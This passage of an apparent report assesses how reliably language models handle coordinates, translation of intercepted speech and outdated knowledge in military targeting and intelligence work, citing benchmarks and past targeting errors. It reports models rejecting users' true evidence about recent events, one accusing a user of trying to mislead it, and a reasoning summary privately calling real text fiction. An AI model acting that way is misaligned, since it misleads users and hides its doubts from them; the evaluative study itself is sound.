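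Grouping digits from the left can put parts of both halves of a grid reference in one token. In the ten-digit reference 1234567890, the easting (distance east) is 12345 and the northing is 67890. GPT-5's tokens would be 123, 456, 789 and 0, so the second token holds two digits of the easting and one of the northing. A space between the halves avoids this. None of the conversion tests below includes MGRS, so the effect on error rates is unknown.

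Bie and colleagues asked six models to add pairs of random numbers, with 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and most models were already making mistakes at 20 digits. Two kinds of error account for 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 63% of GPT-5's. In the first, the model misaligns the two numbers, as if one of them had an extra zero. In the second, it gets a carry wrong because a column adds up to 9 or 10. For example, it might answer 893 instead of 793 when adding 452 and 341, because the tens column adds up to 9.

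GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no short token at the end, so tokenization is probably part of the cause. The best tokenization scheme is less clear. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which single-digit tokens gave better arithmetic, but in the tests by Bie and colleagues, single-digit models misaligned numbers more often.

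An MGRS easting has at most five digits, and language models can usually add and subtract numbers that short. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), four older open models got at least 98.5% of simple additions and subtractions right. Converting a position from one format to another is much harder for models.

### Coordinate formats and two small mistakes

The table gives one point, near the border between Iraq and Iran, in four formats.

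| Format | The point |
|---|---|
| Degrees, minutes and seconds | 34°30′00″ N, 45°30′00″ E |
| Decimal degrees | 34.5000, 45.5000 |
| UTM, to the nearest 100 m | Zone 38 north, 545,900 m east, 3,817,700 m north |
| MGRS, to 100 m | 38S ND 459 177 |

A degree has 60 minutes and a minute has 60 seconds, so

decimal degrees = degrees + minutes/60 + seconds/3600

Universal Transverse Mercator (UTM) divides most of the globe into zones six degrees wide and gives positions in metres within each zone. MGRS is a shorter way of writing UTM. Here the letters ND replace the leading digits, 5 and 38.

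Suppose a model reads 34°30′ N (34.50°) as 34.30°. The point ends up 0.2 degrees, or about 22 km, too far south. If the model misreads the longitude in the same way, the point also moves 18 km west, and the total error is about 29 km. The wrong values are valid coordinates, so they don't look odd. The opposite mistake is easier to catch when it produces an impossible value, such as 34.75° misread as 34°75′.

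Copying can go wrong too. An MGRS easting of 12345 copied as 13245 puts the point 900 m too far east. When someone swaps two neighbouring digits,

error = 9 × difference between the digits × place value of the right-hand digit

Swapping two adjacent digits in an MGRS easting can move the position by 9 m if they are at the end of the number, or by up to 81 km if they are at the start. MGRS has no check digit like the one that exposes most such swaps in bank card numbers, so 13245 is as valid an easting as 12345.

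### Tests of conversion, distance and direction

*GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) tested 14 models without tools and with reasoning set low or switched off. GPT-5.1 scored 99.9 out of 100 for calculating both distances and compass bearings between two given points. It scored 90.8 for converting between latitude and longitude and two map projections, one of them UTM. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored 20.7 for these conversions, and the average was 39.3.

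The paper describes its scoring of numerical answers in two ways, as average percentage error and as pass or fail within a tolerance, so the score of 90.8 may not mean that nine in ten conversions were right. A small percentage error can also be large enough to matter in targeting, since 0.1% of 1,000 km is 1 km.

In one sample error, GPT-4.1 converted the position of Ngong, a town in Kenya, to UTM, but the easting was 25 km off and the northing was missing a digit. The northing would put the town in Antarctica, beyond the southern limit of the UTM grid. A simple range check would therefore reject the northing, but it would miss the error in the easting.

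Models also sometimes get the letters and signs of coordinates wrong. GPT-4.1 converted a point in Somalia to degrees, minutes and seconds with every digit right but swapped the N and the E, so the letters put the point in southern France. *Coordinates from Context* (2025) reports that models from several families flipped the sign of a latitude or longitude. For example, −95.163 became 95.163, which moves a point in the central United States to Asia.

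Some of the low scores may come from the test itself. Models had to choose whether one point lay north, south, east or west of another, and even GPT-5.1, whose bearings were nearly perfect, scored only 70.7. In one printed question, the answer key has a point in Portugal lying west of one in Kenya, but the initial bearing from the Kenyan point to the Portuguese one is about 321 degrees, which is closer to north.

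When a prompt doesn't include coordinates, models sometimes guess directions from what they associate with a country. Portland, Oregon, is further north than Toronto, but models tended to place Toronto further north because Canada is north of the United States. Adding the coordinates to the prompt raised GPT-4.1's score on ten such questions from 70% to 100%. On eight questions designed to expose two other biases, it scored zero with or without coordinates.

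Models also often fail to name the city at a given coordinate. In GPSBench, they named the right country 59–97% of the time, depending on the model, but the right city only 1–23% of the time. They often chose a larger city nearby. Average accuracy for cities was 14.7% in North America and 5.0% in the Middle East.

Consistent answers can still be wrong, as with the medical questions that She and colleagues repeated. *The World As Large Language Models See It* (2025) asked two older models for the coordinates of one landmark 100 times. GPT-4o's typical error was 268 m and Gemini 2.0 Flash's was 317 m. Gemini's answers varied by only about 20 m but clustered around a point 316 m too far north.

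Few tests work at the scale of a single building. *LimoBench* (2026) has street-level questions about one city in Indiana, but only ten for each type of task, so it can give only rough error rates. In *MultiGlobeQA*, Böckling, Nosova and colleagues (2026) include 946 questions that show a picture of a place instead of its name. They chose visually distinctive places such as landmarks and monuments, but an analyst is more likely to need the location of an ordinary warehouse.

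### Planning with maps and orders

Military planning uses these skills together. *Mil-SCORE* (Palnitkar, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a project involving the US Army Research Laboratory, tested them on a training scenario with an operation order, 50 maps and files of unit positions. Experts wrote more than 100 questions about where units are, how large an area is, which route is best and what is likely to happen next. Some questions describe a mission that cannot succeed, to test whether the model recognises this.

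The researchers ran 60 of the questions on four models. Each model had to find the relevant files itself and answer within ten steps.

| Type of question (20 of each) | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact from one source | 40% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Several facts from one source | 60% | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| Several sources combined | 75% | 70% | 30% | 0% |
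| All 60 | 58% | 52% | 27% | 22% |

These figures are weaker evidence about map reading than they seem, because Sonnet and Gemini often used up their steps describing what they planned to do, and unfinished answers counted as wrong. GPT-4o went straight to the files. Sonnet probably scored zero more because of the ten-step limit than because it couldn't combine sources, and GPT-4o led Gemini by only four questions.

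GPT-4o and Gemini did worst on the simplest questions. Palnitkar and colleagues think the models tried to answer these from memory without opening a file. That would be dangerous in a planning tool, because a model cannot know from training where an order places a unit.

The paper does not separate errors in coordinates or distances from other errors. The researchers shrank each map to at most 1,024 pixels on its longer side, which may have made small labels unreadable. Long documents may also have lowered the scores, since accuracy tends to fall as models take in more text. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and a newer model with a larger step budget could do much better.

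### Passing the calculation to ordinary software

A model can pick out the numbers, call a program to do the arithmetic, and put the result in its answer. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it got nearly all additions right, even very long ones. It made the remaining errors when it didn't call the tool or miscopied the tool's result.

Böckling and colleagues tested the same remedy on geographic questions. They gave four models the facts needed for each answer, such as the coordinates of two towns, and compared the models' answers with and without a Python interpreter.

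| Model | Correct, without Python | Correct, with Python | Correct among answered, without Python | Correct among answered, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 36% | 62% | 59% | 77% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 8% | 55% | 55% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25% | 45% | 39% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57% | 60% | 64% | 82% |

The Qwen models improved partly because they answered more questions. Gemini answered fewer questions with Python than without it, but a larger share of its answers was right. Gemini's improvement may be more valuable for targeting, because leaving a coordinate blank is safer than giving a wrong one.

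When given the facts and Python, the four models averaged 94% accuracy on coordinate questions and 89% on directions, but only 13% on questions about H3 and S2, two systems of grid cells used in mapping software. The test did not include MGRS. Like H3 and S2, MGRS uses a code that a model would struggle to work out unaided, so the military should give models a dedicated MGRS converter instead of expecting them to write one.

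These results partly support Andrew Markoff, who doubts that models like Claude can do the time and space calculations that a large raid requires. Software does many of those calculations better, but even the best model in the test, given the right facts and Python, failed to answer 38% of the questions correctly. Böckling and colleagues did not test the largest commercial models.

Extra training looks like a weaker remedy. Truong and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on thousands of GPSBench examples, and its score on polygon areas rose from 0 to 26. But its score on converting between map projections fell from 9.7 to 6.6, and its score on bearings fell from 90.5 to 78.2.

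A calculator can't correct a number that the model has extracted wrongly from the text. *EDDA-Coordinata* (2026) tested extraction on old encyclopedias. When both coordinates were in degrees and minutes, a small specially trained model extracted 98% exactly and a GPT model 91%. When they also had seconds, the small model fell to 56%, while the GPT model stayed at 91%. Even with a perfect converter, the GPT model would normally give the right result for only those 91%.

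Simple checks can catch many of these mistakes. A program can search the original report for every grid reference in a summary, which would expose 13245 if the report said 12345. It can also convert a result back to the original format. The wrong value 34.30° becomes 34°18′, which does not match the 34°30′ in the report. Neither check works if the model copies a real coordinate that belongs to something else, such as the position of friendly troops.

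### Two human errors

An American air controller made that kind of mistake near Kandahar, Afghanistan, on 5 December 2001. A senior defence official described the sequence to Loeb (2002), in *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery*. The controller had already given a Taliban position to a Navy jet in degrees, minutes and seconds. He had recalculated it in decimal degrees for a B-52 bomber and written down the result when the battery in his GPS receiver died. After he replaced the battery, the receiver displayed its own position, as it was designed to, and he radioed that position to the bomber.

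The bomb killed three American soldiers and injured Hamid Karzai, who became Afghanistan's interim leader. The official counted five Afghans dead, but local accounts in the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* put the number at about 25. Both newspapers relied on anonymous officials to explain the cause, and the military had not yet finished its investigation.

The radioed numbers matched those on the receiver's screen, so comparing them would not have revealed the mistake, but a program that measured the distance from the target to the controller would have caught it immediately.

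The Chinese embassy in Belgrade was bombed on 7 May 1999 after a CIA officer picked it by mistake. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency, about 300 metres away. The CIA knew the headquarters' street address, but none of the three maps it consulted showed the building. The officer estimated the location by comparing addresses on different streets, a method that the State Department's account in the Nautilus Institute's *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (2015) calls totally unsuitable for precision targeting.

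The CIA's director explained to Congress why nobody caught the location error that led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade (Tenet, 1999, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*). Military reviewers checked the coordinates against a database entry for the same target, where an analyst had entered the same wrong location. The databases still listed the embassy at its old site, about four miles away. The target package included no warning about how an officer had estimated the location, so the estimate took on "the mantle of fact". In the 2026 Minab strike, the location was right but the description of the building was out of date.

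A language model could easily repeat the Belgrade mistake by turning a vague description into an exact-looking coordinate. A ten-digit MGRS reference implies precision to one metre, even if the model guessed the digits.

These two cases do not show whether people or models make more mistakes with coordinates. Tenet said NATO had struck many hundreds of targets in 78 days with very few errors, but he was defending his agency and gave no error rate. None of the tests above compared models with military staff on the same tasks.

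Tenet's main lesson for targeting in cities was that people who nominate a target should state how they determined its location and how confident they are in it. Software could apply this to target folders written by a model by recording the source document, the original wording and every conversion beside each coordinate.

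## Foreign languages, dialects and intercepted speech

A person or a program has to turn foreign speech from an intercepted call into English text before an analyst can check a name or location in it. The best machine translation now matches or beats professional translators on ordinary text in major languages, and at least one commercial model handles clear speech in several Arabic dialects. Results are much worse for languages with little text online, and transcription software sometimes produces sentences that nobody spoke when a recording contains noise or silence.

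### From audio to summary

Suppose a militia member in Iraq phones his cousin on a bad line and says in Iraqi Arabic that he will bring some things to the school on Thursday if the van is running, but not before dark. Each stage of processing the call can add an error.

| Stage | Possible error | Why later readers may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | Static covers the word "not". | The transcript may not mark the gap. |
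| Transcript | The software fills a pause with a sentence that nobody spoke. | The sentence is grammatical and has a normal time stamp. |
| Translation | "I" becomes "we", so one man becomes a group. | The English reads smoothly. |
| Summary | The condition about the van disappears. | Readers expect a summary to leave things out. |

PBS reported a real case of the translation error in the table. Machine translation changed "I" to "we" in an Afghan asylum seeker's Dari statement, which created a false inconsistency in the account.

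Errors build up as speech is transcribed, translated and summarized, and each program normally receives only the text from the previous one. A translation model has no information about static on the line, so it translates an invented sentence as fluently as a real one. Linking each sentence of the summary to the matching seconds of audio would let a linguist check it quickly.

Some newer models take in audio directly and answer questions about it. This removes the transcription step, but it can leave the linguist without a transcript to compare with the recording.

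### Why some languages are harder

A standard language is the form that schools teach and newspapers and officials use. A dialect is the form that people in a particular place or group speak, and it can differ from the standard in vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation. Arabs write formal documents in Modern Standard Arabic but talk on the phone in a dialect such as Iraqi, Yemeni or Moroccan Arabic. The word *afiya* means good health in Syria and fire in Morocco, so a model that mistakes the dialect could turn a polite greeting into a threat.

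Researchers call a language low-resource when little text or recorded speech is available for training. Pashto, one of Afghanistan's two main languages, has 60–80 million native speakers, about as many as Korean or Italian, but far less text online. Private conversation is scarce online in any language. An Israeli intelligence source told +972 Magazine that the web has too few transcripts of spoken Arabic to train a large model (*Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*).

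Tokenisation adds to the problem. Developers choose a model's tokens by finding common strings of characters in its training text, much of which is English, so a common English word usually gets its own token while a Pashto word may need several. In the standard computer encoding, each Pashto letter takes two bytes, so a tokeniser that falls back on single bytes would turn a six-letter word into 12 tokens. A Pashto conversation therefore takes more computation to process than the same conversation in English and fills more of the context window, and the model has to infer meaning from fragments of words.

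Developers also have few suitable recordings for testing. *Arab Voices* (Sullivan, Elmadany and colleagues, 2026) gathers 31 sets of transcribed Arabic speech. The largest, mainly in standard Arabic, has about 1,900 hours, but there are only 40 hours in the set of Iraqi telephone calls and five in the set of Yemeni conversation. For Persian, *PARSA-Bench* (2026) has 7,645 samples, but its tests of identifying names and speakers' intentions use computer-generated voices.

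### Results for Arabic and Persian

In *PolySpeech-100* (2026), a test of speech understanding, Gemini 3 Flash scored 98% on both Mesopotamian Arabic (spoken in Iraq) and Najdi (spoken in central Saudi Arabia). Open models struggled to reach 60%. OpenAI's GPT-Audio-mini did surprisingly badly on dialects, perhaps because its training data were mostly formal Arabic. At least one commercial model can therefore now understand some Arabic dialects, but a buyer can't assume that another company's model will do as well.

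*Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (Jon, Bondok and Bojar, 2026) tested written translation between English and 16 varieties of Arabic. One measure was BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, scored 24 when translating into Egyptian Arabic, 15 into Iraqi and 8 into Tunisian.

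Those scores make the model look worse than it is. Dialects have no standard spelling, so a good translation may share few exact words with the human version. When people rated 100 of the Egyptian translations, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 96 out of 100 for accuracy. BLEU scores were also higher for translation from Arabic into English, the direction that US analysts usually need. Jon and colleagues warn that some models may have seen the test sentences in training.

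Larger models generally do better. In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026), a language model graded translations between standard Arabic and dialect out of 5. GPT-5 averaged 4.3 to 4.7, depending on the region, while ALLaM-7B, a small model built for Arabic, averaged 3.5 for the Gulf. *Jais 2* (2026) presents an open family of models trained mainly for Arabic. The largest often came close to the leading closed models in dialect translation, and because it is open, a military could run it on a secret network.

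A model can translate fluently without having local knowledge. *Beyond Fluency* (2026) put 31 questions in Saudi dialect to Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, and found 466 errors. If each model answered each question once, that is almost four errors per answer. Saudi experts chose questions that require lived experience and that a web search would not answer, so ordinary requests would produce fewer errors. But people on the phone also assume that the listener has a lot of local knowledge.

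There is less evidence on Persian. *PerHalluEval* (2025) tested 12 models, some of them commercial, and found that they had notable trouble detecting hallucinations in Persian text. Researchers rarely test models separately on Dari, the Afghan form of Persian, and good results on Iranian Persian may not carry over to it.

### Pashto

The usual measure of transcription quality is

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

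The word error rate can exceed 100% because software can add any number of words that the speaker didn't say. *Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto* (Rahman, 2026) measured this rate for people reading sentences aloud, using models with no extra training in Pashto.

| Model | Word error rate, controlled recordings | Word error rate, volunteers' own devices | Output in Pashto script |
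|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 90% | 95% | 1% |
| MMS-1B | 44% | 62% | 95% |
| SeamlessM4T v2 | 44% | 40% | 97% |
| OmniASR | 48% | 45% | 94% |

Whisper, OpenAI's open-weight transcription model, almost always replaced Pashto's special letters with letters used in Arabic, Dari or Urdu. An analyst who reads none of these languages would not notice, and a translation model might still turn the result into fluent English. *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026) found that Whisper never applied its label for Pashto, and attributes this to the training data, which contained almost no Pashto.

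Extra training helps, but the gains can shrink on new recordings. One specialised model had a reported error rate of 14%, but Rahman measured 35% and 59% on two other sets of recordings. The best specialised models got about a third of the words wrong. In comparable languages, error rates are 30–80% higher for conversation than for reading aloud, so Rahman projects a rate of 46–64% for conversational Pashto. The study did not include Gemini or other leading commercial models that accept audio, which may do better.

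### Mixed languages

Code-switching means mixing languages within a sentence or conversation. For example, a Palestinian might use the Hebrew word for a checkpoint, *machsom*, in an Arabic sentence. *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) tested models on questions in 16 language pairs and found that mixing lowered performance by about 11% on average. Models performed better when the text was more heavily mixed.

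*Lost in the Mix* (2025) replaced nouns in English questions with Arabic ones, and ALLaM-7B's accuracy fell by about six percentage points. *MuBench* (2025) found that larger models improved more on single languages than on mixed text, so a model's scores in Arabic and Hebrew do not show how well it handles a conversation that mixes the two.

Mixing languages also makes documents harder to find. In *Code-Switching Information Retrieval* (2026), a search model trained mainly on English lost about 10 to 15 points on average when the text mixed languages. For Japanese mixed with English, its score for ranking documents by relevance fell from 60 to 26. An analyst's search could therefore miss an important call even if the transcript and translation are correct.

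### Sentences nobody spoke

Whisper turns sound into numbers, then uses a language model to write text from those numbers. When the sound contains little information, the language model writes whatever text is likely, including phrases such as "thank you for watching".

Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested Whisper large-v3 on recordings without speech. The model wrote words for 62% of clips of quiet room noise, 90% of clips of other sounds and 97% of music clips. It produced at least a full stop for every clip, so the hallucination rate would be 100% if punctuation counted. An earlier experiment found a rate of 40% on a different set of sounds, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026).

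The rate is much lower when people are talking. Zolkepli recounts a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues of more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection for research on the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained entire invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these were harmful, for example because they described violence or made up associations between people. At those rates, 10,000 intercepted clips would produce about 100 transcripts with inventions, about 38 of them harmful.

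Long pauses made hallucinations more common in that study. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) tested another trigger by adding sounds before and after 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly. The added sounds caused many hallucinations.

Recording quality matters too. Zolkepli searched several collections for long repetitions and for words transcribed where a detector found no speech. The search flagged 55% of noisy YouTube clips, 3% of clips from meetings with distant microphones, 0.4% of conference-call clips and 0.05% of clips from parliamentary debates. Audio from a bug hidden in a room probably resembles the meeting clips more than the debate clips.

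Software can remove silent stretches before transcription, which helps, but training a model to output nothing when no one is speaking can make it miss real speech. One Malaysian version of Whisper wrote words for only 17% of the room-noise clips and recovered only 41% of short phrases that people had actually spoken, compared with 70% for the original. Zolkepli also trained a model on recordings without speech and on computer-generated speech containing the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. That model wrote words for 2% of the room-noise clips and recovered 83% of the real phrases, but it still wrote words for 48% of a set of real recordings without voices.

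### Comparison with human translators

Machine translations of ordinary text are now better than many human ones. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, reviewed an annual translation competition in which experts mark errors in both human and machine output. The human version ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024, which were English–German, English–Spanish and Japanese–Chinese. All three pairs have plenty of training text.

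Humans remain far ahead on difficult passages. For *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) collected texts that most of the leading systems they tried had mistranslated. Each text came with rules for judging the translation, such as requiring a masculine word for two male nurses. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 37–44% of the items, depending on which model checked the answers, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28–36%. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 5–9%. Human translations passed 90–100%, but this comparison favours humans because the translators also wrote the rules. The published results do not include GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable.

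Zouhar and colleagues also asked people fluent in both languages to rate some of the translations. Without the rules, they gave the human versions 81 out of 100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77. With the rules, they gave the human versions 91 and Gemini's 68. Fluent readers therefore missed many of the errors until they knew what to look for, and an analyst who reads only English would be even less likely to notice them.

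Automatic checks also miss errors. Kim and colleagues changed names in human reference translations, then used common scoring programs to compare machine translations with them. The score should fall when the reference contains the wrong name, but even the two best programs gave a higher score about a quarter of the time. A high automatic score is therefore poor evidence that a translated call names the right person.

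The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The False Hope of AI for Warzone Language Needs* (2026) argues that the United States and Britain should train more military linguists instead of investing in AI translation. Some of its evidence comes from much older technology, such as machine translation during the Bosnian War, but the paper also shows that linguists are scarce, with only three of eight active-duty Army special operations formations meeting their language targets in 2023. Without machine translation, many calls may not be translated at all. Models could sort the recordings, and linguists could listen to any call that could support a strike or an arrest.

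### Slang and code words

A correct translation can still fail to convey what the speaker meant. Suppose members of a militant cell agree to call an attack a wedding. They make one in every 1,000 mentions of weddings in the recorded calls, and half of their mentions refer to attacks. If software flagged every mention of a wedding, only one flag in 2,000 would refer to an attack. If it could identify the cell's members and flag only their mentions, one flag in two would.

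The word "wedding" is the same whether the speaker means a wedding or an attack, so more training in Arabic would not help the model tell them apart. The model needs the speaker's history, and a cell can change its code at any time. The safest translation keeps "wedding" and puts any guess about its meaning in a separate note, because replacing it with "attack" without saying so presents an inference as evidence.

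Context can greatly improve translation. When Zouhar and colleagues showed models the rules for each difficult item before they translated it, the average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%. Some of the rules gave away the answer, so a list of known nicknames and slang would probably help less. When the models wrote their own rules first, the pass rate was only 13%, which suggests that they often fail to identify the information they lack.

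### Israel's model trained on intercepts

*Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) revealed that Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, was building its own language model. The Guardian published the report in March 2025 as part of a joint investigation with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call.

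Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, described its origins in a public lecture. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, the army set up a team to explore military uses of such models. OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access to its model or to let the unit run the model on an offline network. Sayedoff also said that existing models could process only standard Arabic, not spoken dialects.

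At first, the team "had no clue how to train a foundation model," Sayedoff said in an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. After the October 2023 attacks, the unit recruited reservists with experience at companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft. According to one of +972 Magazine's sources, they trained the model on 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance of Palestinians. The Jerusalem Post noted that it covered Lebanese as well as Palestinian dialects. Even dull calls were useful, since the aim was to teach the model how people speak.

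The model was still in training in late 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the army had begun using it. It was meant to answer questions about individuals, such as whether two people had ever met. Ori Goshen, whose company AI21 Labs had employees working on the project as reservists, saw value in searching scattered records this way but warned that the answers often make no sense.

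Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that the army was using the private conversations of people not suspected of any crime to build a tool that could later be used to cast suspicion on them. He also called language models "guessing machines" whose errors could incriminate people. Nadim Nashif of the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh called the project a continuing violation of Palestinians' rights. Some intelligence sources worried less about accuracy than about the number of arrests, because a vague suspicion is often enough to detain someone without trial in the West Bank. The army said only that it uses technology through a rigorous process to ensure maximum accuracy.

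Sayedoff's complaint about dialects was probably fair in 2022, but it is out of date for the best commercial models, given the results for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5. The army still needs an offline system. It later bought access to OpenAI's model through Microsoft's cloud, but a supplier can withdraw access. In September 2025 Microsoft cut Unit 8200 off from some of its technology because the unit had stored surveillance data in breach of Microsoft's terms, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025). Nobody has published error rates for the Israeli model, so outsiders cannot tell whether the intercepts made it more accurate than a commercial one.

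According to two former senior military leaders cited by the NZ Herald, an internal audit found that some other Israeli AI systems for Arabic failed to understand key slang words and phrases. Reports to senior leaders also did not state whether a finding came from an analyst or from AI, so the leaders could not tell which findings a linguist needed to check. In 2025, the head of the Israeli intelligence corps' language school said the Gaza war had shown that technology cannot replace people in language work, and that the army planned to recruit more people for it.

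## Outdated knowledge in a changing war

Even a perfect translation of an intercepted call will mislead an analyst a week later if the rockets it mentions have moved. A language model can be out of date because its training data stop at a certain date, or because the documents it retrieves describe a situation that has since changed. Live search can supply information from after the training cutoff, but it also returns old documents, and models often follow these even when they would have answered correctly without them.

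### Stated and effective cutoffs

Anthropic describes a model's knowledge cutoff as the date up to which its knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives a cutoff of January 2026 for a model released that June, so the model had learned nothing about the war with Iran, which began about three months before the release. Anthropic says its newest Claude models have a cutoff of June 2026, so by December they were missing about six months of events.

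A model's knowledge of a thinly covered topic usually ends well before its stated training cutoff. People keep writing about an event for years, so training data that end in June contain only the first few weeks of writing about a battle in May. Older text also outnumbers newer text. Suppose 60 web pages place a brigade's headquarters in one town, then the brigade moves two months before the cutoff and three pages mention the new town. Pretraining teaches a model to match the frequencies in its data, so without other clues it would name the old town about 95% of the time (60/63). This is less of a problem for an event like a change of president, which produces thousands of new pages within hours.

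*Dated Data* (2024) uses the term "effective cutoff" for the date when a model's knowledge of a particular source actually ends, and finds that this date often differs greatly from the stated cutoff. This is partly because new collections of web pages contain many old pages, and partly because developers' software for removing duplicates misses some older versions of the same text.

*LLMLagBench* (2025) looked for dates after which a model's knowledge drops off. Several models had two such dates, which fits the idea that a model's knowledge becomes sparse before it ends.

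| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Cutoff stated by the model | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | 2021 | April 2023, August 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Cohere Command A | July 2024 | June 2024 | February 2023, April 2024 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | None | October 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| DeepSeek V3 | None | September 2023 | July 2024 |

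Asking a model for its cutoff is a poor check, because all but one of these models gave a date earlier than their last measured drop. The developer's stated cutoff can also be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) found that a model may have information about events up to a few months after that date. To check how current its model is on a particular front, a unit should ask it about events there whose dates the unit already knows.

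### Missing, denied and mixed-up events

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the search service Perplexity. They found significant accuracy problems in 20% of the answers, and outdated information was one of the most common problems. In late May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis as pope, five weeks after his death. It also named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as NATO's secretary general after both had left office. In these cases the model lacked the new fact or failed to look it up.

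Denying a new fact is worse, because the user has already supplied it. On 3 January 2026, a few hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen", and Perplexity suggested that such claims came from misinformation, according to extracts in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

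Gemini 3 made a similar error about the date. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it the day before its release in November 2025, at first without web access. Its pretraining data ended in 2024, and it would not accept that the year was 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion About the Year* reports that it rejected his evidence and suggested he was trying to mislead it. A web search corrected the error, but a model on an offline laptop or a secret network cannot search the public web.

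Training against hallucination may contribute to models' denial of real recent events. A good model should object when a user mentions an invented brigade, as in the PhantomBench test, but it cannot tell from its training data alone whether an unfamiliar event is fictional or just recent. The model's doubt may also not appear in its response. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a writer who asked Gemini 3 Pro to edit nonfiction about recent events. The model edited the text, but a summary of its reasoning called the text a "purely fictional scenario".

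Models also mix old and new facts in one answer. Copilot told a Dutch broadcaster that Francis was the current pope and that he had died on 21 April 2025. In another answer, it said a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. A careful reader would notice the contradiction in the answer about the pope. A summary that gives a brigade's new commander but last year's troop numbers has no such contradiction, and the new name makes the old numbers look current.

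### When a document contradicts the model's memory

If an analyst supplies a new report, the model has to set aside what it learned in training. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 factual questions, such as who directed a certain film, and then repeated each question with a false statement in front of it. In another test, the models gave their own answers before seeing the false statement. The table shows how often the models adopted the false statement.

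| Model | Statement came with the question | Statement came after the model's answer, obscure subjects | Statement came after the model's answer, famous subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 95% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 64% | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 85% | 54% |

Jeripity Venkata measured fame by Wikipedia page views, as a stand-in for how firmly the model had learned the fact. Except for Gemini, the models held on to well-learned facts much more often once they had stated them. They were right to resist the statements contradicting those facts, which were false, but they may also resist a correct update. An analyst who asks a question, gets an outdated answer and then pastes in a new report is therefore more likely to see the model stick to its first answer. Starting a new conversation and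 supplying the report with the question is safer.

Instructions had a larger effect than fame. When instructed to use only the document, all five models adopted the false statement every time. When they were instructed to rely on their own knowledge, the rate fell to 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for Claude and 12% for Gemini, but only to 51% for Llama and 71% for DeepSeek.

Earlier experiments gave different results. As Jeripity Venkata recounts, Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept their learned answer over the document's about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models followed the document about 96% of the time. Longpre's team swapped names in existing passages, which left clues that didn't fit the new names, while Xie's team used fluent new passages. The leading models of 2026 are close to the 2024 figure, but the tests differ too much to show how far models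 have changed since 2021.

Newer models still have trouble with harder tasks. *Task Matters* (2025) gave models tasks that they should have solved from the supplied text alone. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 percentage points lower when the text implausibly contradicted its memory than when there was no contradiction. This is a serious weakness for intelligence work, because the day's most important report may well be implausible.

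### What search does and does not fix

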